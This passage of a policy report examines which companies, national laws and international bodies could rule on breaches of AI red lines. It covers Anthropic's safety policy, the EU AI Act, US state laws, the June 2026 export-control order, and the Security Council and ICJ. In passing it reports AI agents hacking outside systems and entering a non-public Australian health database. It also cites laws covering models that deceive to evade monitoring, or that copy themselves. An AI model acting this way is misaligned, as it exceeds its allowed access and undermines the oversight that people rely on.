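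The ruling required very little of Anthropic. Its plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for security threats, checking its models' behaviour more systematically, and running ambitious research projects on security. It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before the ruling. The plan does not require a pause. A clear lead would oblige Anthropic to delay, but it could hardly claim one with rivals close behind. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. According to IT之家, it was also considering a change to the policy that would keep people in control of developing frontier models.

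The ruling makes it unclear whether one of the policy's few firm duties applies. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, a report on its current models might not require that review, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it does.

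Outside reviewers can influence Anthropic but cannot overrule it. After METR reviewed the February 2026 report, Anthropic prepared changes to the text, and METR published its original review and an updated one. For a review of another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it did neither. The policy promises more freedom to reviewers in its formal process, who may publish anything that isn't confidential. METR's reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review, written by Claude, of the misalignment assessment of Claude models.

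### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls were working, and to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

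Companies already check their accounts in much this way. But a financial auditor applies accounting standards that the company did not write, and the accord set no equivalent standard for AI. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls worked as designed even if its threshold was far too high. The auditors' reports would also go to the company's board, which answers to shareholders.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Each step the companies agreed to takes place within a single firm, so it isn't obvious how one would police another. The accord came with no penalty or enforcer. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name an overseer within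 days. He named nobody at the signing, and it is unclear whether he ever appointed one.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord leaves room for later laws. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), published three days after the signing, argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

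### What companies know and what they stand to lose

Companies have advantages as judges. They see their models months before anyone else, and their staff understand the tests well enough to know when a result is misleading. They can also act immediately, as OpenAI did when it paused its training runs in August and September. An outside judge would need time to learn the same facts and would add to the risk of leaks.

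Self-judgment may also encourage candour. Anthropic volunteered that it had missed a deadline in 2024 and that it had once failed to notice its acceleration. A company that expected to be fined for each failure it admitted might look less carefully for them.

But the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed also run the business that would slow down if they said yes. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which is the activity its research threshold is supposed to govern, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people with the relevant knowledge had warned the executives, who had other priorities.

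Competition would be a problem even for a company with sincere leaders. Anthropic gave it as the reason for withdrawing its strongest commitment, and the same reasoning applies to any developer that expects less careful rivals to carry on. A judge independent of the companies could apply one rule to all of them, so a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop too.

The companies accept much of this. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In the meantime, it proposes to develop voluntary standards with the other leading labs, with or without government support.

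## Which national and regional laws name an authority that can rule on a breach?

The European Union has gone furthest in empowering authorities to rule on breaches of AI red lines. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some practices outright and lets public authorities fine companies that break the bans. US state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, so a court can rule on whether a company followed its own policies but rarely on whether its model was too dangerous. Congress has passed neither kind of law, but in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

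### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
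- inferring people's emotions at work or school
- using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

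The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law to draw such lines. Nearly all of them prohibit particular uses of AI. A model that can copy itself to another server would cross the first line on the Beijing list, but no European authority could punish its developer under Article 5 just for building it.

National authorities enforce the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles breaches by EU institutions. A company that breaches a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can challenge the national authority's decision in that country's courts.

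Many countries were slow to name their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. Accounts also differ on when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, while a European Commission report gives August 2026, probably because the Act's provisions on fines took effect on the earlier date and its provisions on market surveillance on the later one. The bans had applied since February 2025, so companies had to obey them for six to eighteen months before anyone could enforce them.

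### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them by trying to provoke misbehaviour, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

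Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for a practice that Article 5 bans. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.

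The Commission investigates, brings the case and decides it, whereas the anti-doping rules don't give all three roles to one body. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Act's enforcement procedure is stronger than the rule it enforces, because the Act does not ban any capability of a general-purpose model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Office would have to decide whether the developer had assessed the danger properly and done enough to reduce it. The Act's rules for these models are therefore closer to a risk threshold than to a red line.

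The detail is in a code of practice that covers loss of control and weapons assistance. Developers that sign it undertake not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. But the code binds only its signatories, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that even they get no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Only harmonised technical standards create that presumption, and none exist yet for general-purpose models. The AI Office will therefore have to decide case by case what is enough to comply. It has contracted METR to help develop methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

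The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which was still open in late November, is the first real test of these powers.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

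SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't forbid any capability or use. It also bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company writes its own rules, but it no longer has the final say on whether it has broken them, because the state's attorney general can take it to court. The threat of a lawsuit does little about a weak framework, which is easy to follow. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

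Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

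Most of the incidents covered by the state definitions involve actual harm, such as a death or injury. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. This is the closest American law comes to the Beijing line on deception. However, California's definition depends on what a model has done, while a breach of the Beijing line would not. California's law also requires the developer only to report the deception, not to shut the model down.

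The Office of Emergency Services collects these reports but cannot rule on them. The office and the attorney general may share them with the governor, legislators and other agencies, but state public-records law exempts them from disclosure. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. These summaries could help with systems that customers and outside testers never see, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

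Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue would probably worry more about the publicity and what might come out in court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

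Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that all three states are right to start with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. The state laws should produce much better evidence about what companies are doing. But if a developer honestly reports that its model has a dangerous ability, and its framework allows the developer to continue, none of the state authorities has a clear basis for finding a breach.

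### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They classified each provision by what it required, whom it covered and whether it was binding. They completed a predefined search before recording that a jurisdiction had no rule, and asked outside experts to check the results.

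Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do and 13 concern a harmful result. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth (roughly five) of those on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability, although both subjects came up at every Global Call workshop.

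The international debate, by contrast, is largely about capabilities, so governments that wanted to put the Beijing red lines into a treaty would find very little national law to copy.

Even where national and regional documents prohibit the same danger, they describe it differently. On loss of control, ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about off switches and limits on self-replication. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. An agent that copied itself without harming or deceiving anyone might fail the New South Wales assessment but comply with the Emirati principles.

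The study also examined who would notice a breach. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% name no means of detecting one. Most of the others leave monitoring to the regulated party or don't specify who should do it, and only about 8 name an independent monitor. Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to name a means of detection (27 of 39 name none), because many of them are in criminal codes that rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

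Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them. South Korea is the only country in the sample that has imposed binding duties on developers on its own initiative, but its AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents.

These figures describe texts, not practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws may understate the pressure on them. The researchers chose the sample for its range, so it isn't representative, and they based their categories partly on the EU's own Act, which favours the EU in the comparison. One author works for The Future Society, a lead organiser of the Global Call. These problems are unlikely to affect the finding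 about enforcement powers much, because it rests on the legal mandates of a few named bodies.

### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that it needs an export licence for a specific item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

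Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had not published the order, so the public learned of it from the company, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In late June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic said the controls had been lifted (Reuters report in Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July.

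Anthropic had no published line to obey and was given no hearing before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A court challenge would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

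The government acted very quickly, and a hearing lasting several months would have been useless against an immediate danger. It may also have had intelligence that it couldn't publish. But the secrecy meant that other developers could not learn from the case which abilities or safeguards would lead the government to send them a similar letter. When the controls ended, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a problem or the government had changed its mind. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce", which sounds more like the end of a negotiation than a ruling.

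### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who would determine a breach | Basis for the decision |
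|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, House) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by granting or refusing approval | A licence that every advanced model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version, House) | Independent verification organisations | The government, through its power to block a model | A judgement that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |

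The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Beijing line on self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would have to choose the limits, so a company could dispute them before they applied as well as after being accused of a breach.

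Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The sponsors promise due process and say the power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That phrase would need as much interpretation as anything in the Beijing text. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same objection to the federal proposals and to recommendations that California published in November. During the first 18 months, the Secretary might have to use the emergency power before CAISI had written the standards. The result could closely resemble the June letter, though with a clearer legal basis.

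None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Whether to do so had been the main dispute over earlier drafts. The June draft of the Great American AI Act could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought that displacing state laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its first version, from July, would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

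Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which companies had already promised to do in the September accord.

### Foreign developers and governments' own systems

An authority can usually act only against companies that do business, or have staff or property, in its territory. The EU AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them "in the Union". An American or Chinese company that sells a model in Europe has to comply, but the AI Office has little or no authority over the company if it keeps the model at home for its own research. If the Office orders a foreign company to withdraw a product from Europe, the company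 can still sell it elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about whether European rules change how foreign companies build their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes one argument that they don't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European regulators more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is convincing for companies that have signed the code and want European customers, but it doesn't apply to a developer that doesn't need European customers.

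China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI put the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies in charge of services offered to the public. The measures deal mainly with content, data and the treatment of users. They don't apply to systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, and they name no authority for frontier risks such as autonomous replication.

Governments have also kept their own most sensitive systems outside these authorities' oversight. The EU Act excludes AI meant exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The study of twenty jurisdictions found similar exclusions in many of them. It left defence out of its counts because governments often don't publish their defence rules. In the United States, a state attorney general generally cannot regulate what the federal government does, and a regulator inside the Commerce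 Department would be poorly placed to overrule the Pentagon.

If a Chinese military laboratory trained a model that could copy itself across networks, the European Commission could not inspect it. The US Commerce Department could try to cut off the laboratory's supply of American chips, but it could not compel the laboratory to hand over test results. Chinese regulators would have no more power over a model built by an American agency.

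## Could any international body rule on a breach today?

No international body can currently issue a binding ruling that a company's AI system has crossed a red line. The UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice can bind states, but the United States and China can veto any Council action against themselves, and neither has given the Court general consent to hear cases against it. The newer AI bodies publish evidence, hold discussions or develop tests, and nobody has to obey them.

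An incident in Australia makes it easier to compare these bodies. On 23 September 2026 the country's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agent did so in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said the agent had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, but that there was no evidence it had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Suppose Australia considered this a serious breach and the US government disagreed. Where could Australia take the dispute?

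### The Security Council

Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Security Council, which can investigate it. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. It can require members to freeze the assets of companies and individuals, and it can order a state to admit inspectors, as it has in some disputes over weapons. No other international body has as much power to obtain evidence about an AI system.

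However, a red line can be crossed without threatening peace. A model merely able to copy itself would breach the Beijing list, but the Council would have little reason to call it a threat to peace.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from voting on its own dispute when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is imposing sanctions. The US could therefore veto any binding measure over the Australian database. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the veto protects most of the companies likely to cross a line. The Council could more easily act against a developer whose country has neither a veto nor a close ally with one.

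The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as what to put on the agenda, so one permanent member cannot stop the Council from discussing AI. France used its month as president to call a meeting on 23 September, the same day as the Australian announcement. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get.

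Four people from outside government spoke: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with verification systems that let states assess frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

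These proposals would help to define and detect breaches and establish the facts. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. A licensing authority would have to decide whether a particular developer or system was acceptable, but it would normally do so before release, not after an incident.

### The International Court of Justice

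Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so Australia could not sue OpenAI there. It would have to sue the United States, and the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by accepting its jurisdiction in advance for disputes with other states that have done the same. Australia has accepted jurisdiction in advance, with some exceptions. The US withdrew its advance acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none. The UK is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one.

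Australia would also have to identify a legal duty that the US had broken. The Beijing statement and the Global Call create none. Its best argument probably comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Australia would have to show that the US government knew, or should have known, what OpenAI's agents might do and failed to take reasonable steps. Even if Australia won, the court would have ruled on how well the US had supervised a company, not on whether the company's system had crossed a red line.

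The Court has weak powers to obtain evidence. It can ask a government for documents and appoint experts, but it can't search a data centre, and if a government refuses, the Court can do little more than record the refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld its naval orders and the Court declined to hold this against it. These limits would be a serious problem in an AI case, where the company would have most of the evidence and its government might prefer not to ask for it.

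A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds the parties and cannot be appealed. If the losing state ignores it, the winner can go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Nicaragua won its case against the US in 1986, and the US vetoed a resolution calling for compliance.

The Court can also give advisory opinions, which need no state's consent. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could vote to ask what existing law requires of states whose companies build dangerous AI. It asked a similar question about climate change, which the Court answered in July 2025. An opinion would not be binding, and the Court might refuse a question that was really about one incident between two states. But an authoritative statement of what governments must do to control their developers would give later complaints a firmer legal basis. This is probably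 the most useful thing any existing international court could do about AI red lines without the agreement of the United States or China.

### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Their job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The mandate excludes military AI. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution is not binding. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

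The Panel finished its first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, who work for an AI policy advocacy group, say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

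In September, as the General Assembly was opening, the Panel published a shorter brief on misaligned AI agents that covered the Hugging Face attack. The brief gave governments an account of the incident from someone other than the company, only weeks after the facts came out. But the Panel cannot demand a company's records, and Australia could not file a complaint and expect a finding.

States could give the Panel a larger role in fact-finding, since it already has experts and a UN mandate. They would have to deal with conflicts of interest first. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, also convened the Beijing meeting and signed the Global Call. This isn't a problem for reviewing research, but a company accused of crossing one of the red lines he has supported could reasonably object to him as a judge.

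### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others that has no procedure for complaints. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its purpose is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons, and hold open and inclusive discussions.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers, calls it the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate to discuss AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives at the session, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI.

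The lawyers found that the participants did not share even a basic idea of the problem. In their statements, the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did Japan or Türkiye. Many participants wanted some coordination of rules, but the statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace. The lawyers thought access to AI technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments.

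This makes the Dialogue a poor place to settle a dispute like Australia's, but it may still be useful for drafting. Diplomats will need somewhere to argue about the wording if almost every country is to accept a definition of a serious AI incident. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

### The network of institutes

Government bodies that test AI have worked together since November 2024 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

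The network's members compare methods, run joint tests and try to agree on how to interpret the results. They could help Australia's experts reproduce what the agent did if OpenAI cooperated. But the network itself cannot demand access to a model, and its members can do so only if their national laws give them that power.

The Global Call's organisers hoped that the institutes could help verify compliance. The network is the existing group best qualified to do the technical work, but a Chinese company would have good reason to distrust findings from a group that includes its main rival's government and not China's. And a country that joined to improve the science of testing hasn't agreed to let the other members judge its companies.

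### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI intended to be legally binding. Countries outside Europe can join, and the US signed in 2024, but a state is fully bound only after it ratifies.

The convention covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list prohibited capabilities. Its closest provision to a red line requires each party to assess for itself whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

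The parties report to a conference of all the parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably. If two parties disagree, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method they both choose. Neither can force the other to go to court, and the convention does not make the European Court of Human Rights responsible for applying it.

The exclusions would also rule out many of the cases that worry the Beijing scientists. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The intrusion into Australia's health database might fall within that exception, but an unreleased model that had only gained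 the ability to copy itself probably would not.

### The US–China channel provides for notice only

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. In May, their governments had agreed in principle to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before the summit, the US proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

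*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the very short texts that both sides published. They are almost identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese write "AI". The two sides set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither text includes anything about investigating an incident, ruling on it or responding to it.

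Even the duty to notify is vague. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In mid-November, EconoTimes found that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. For now, each government can decide for itself whether to notify the other.

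US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. Exchanging methods could make their tests more similar, but neither country would be checking the other's models.

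Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is thin evidence of a new commitment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

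Notice alone still has some value. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick call from Washington could prevent a much worse response.

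Such a call would also largely settle attribution, since the US would be telling China that the agents came from an American company. For the same reason, a government that feared blame or a demand for compensation might stay silent. Under the published terms, the other government would then have no one to complain to.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing of models. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

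The Paris Call goes a little further than the US–China channel because outside testers could produce evidence that a company had not chosen to publish. But the words "where appropriate" let a company decide that testing is not appropriate. Like the US–China channel, the Paris Call provides a way to give notice but not to rule on a breach. It sets no common limit, so testers could report how dangerous a model was, but nobody could rule on that basis that it was too dangerous.

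American companies signed the Paris Call without their government. AI companies could in principle accept an outside judge by contract, as athletes do, but signatories of the Paris Call are not asked to.

The table compares all eight bodies and arrangements.

| Body or arrangement | Who can bring a matter | What evidence it can compel | What it can decide | Is the decision binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
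| Security Council | Any UN member; the Secretary-General | Can order states to admit inspectors | That there is a threat to peace; sanctions or force | Yes, on all UN members, unless a permanent member vetoes it |
| ICJ, cases between states | States, if both sides have consented | Can request documents but not seize them | Whether a state has broken an existing legal duty | Yes, on the states in the case |
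| ICJ, advisory opinions | The General Assembly and other authorised UN bodies | None | What the law requires | No |
| Scientific Panel | No complaints procedure | None | Scientific assessments only | No |
| Global Dialogue | No complaints procedure | None | Nothing about individual cases | No |
| Network of institutes | No complaints procedure | None beyond members' national powers | Shared methods and test results | No |
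| Council of Europe convention | States that are parties | Regular reports from parties | Recommendations; help with settling disputes | Duties bind the parties, but recommendations do not |
| US–China channel | Either government | None | Nothing; it carries alerts | No |
| Paris Call | No complaints procedure | None; outside testing "where appropriate" | Nothing; signatories share alerts | No |

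### What governments say they want

The US government accepts talks but rejects any international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Stan reports that after the summit with Xi, Kratsios wrote that the US was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue" on superintelligence but would reject "a globalist scheme of control". Trump gave a more practical reason in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

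Washington can accept a hotline on these terms, because each government keeps its own decisions. A tribunal that could rule against an American company would be very hard to reconcile with those terms. Russia's position is similar on this point. Its deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council that states should decide on controls nationally, and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus (尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

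China describes itself as a supporter of international governance. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Council for more solidarity and cooperation, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China's premier had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation the year before.

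This position is much more favourable to international institutions than the American one, but that doesn't mean China would let one of them judge a Chinese laboratory. Sharing technology, coordinating standards or holding regular meetings could satisfy Fu's appeal for cooperation. China would face a harder choice if another government proposed a body that could inspect Chinese data centres and rule on what it found.

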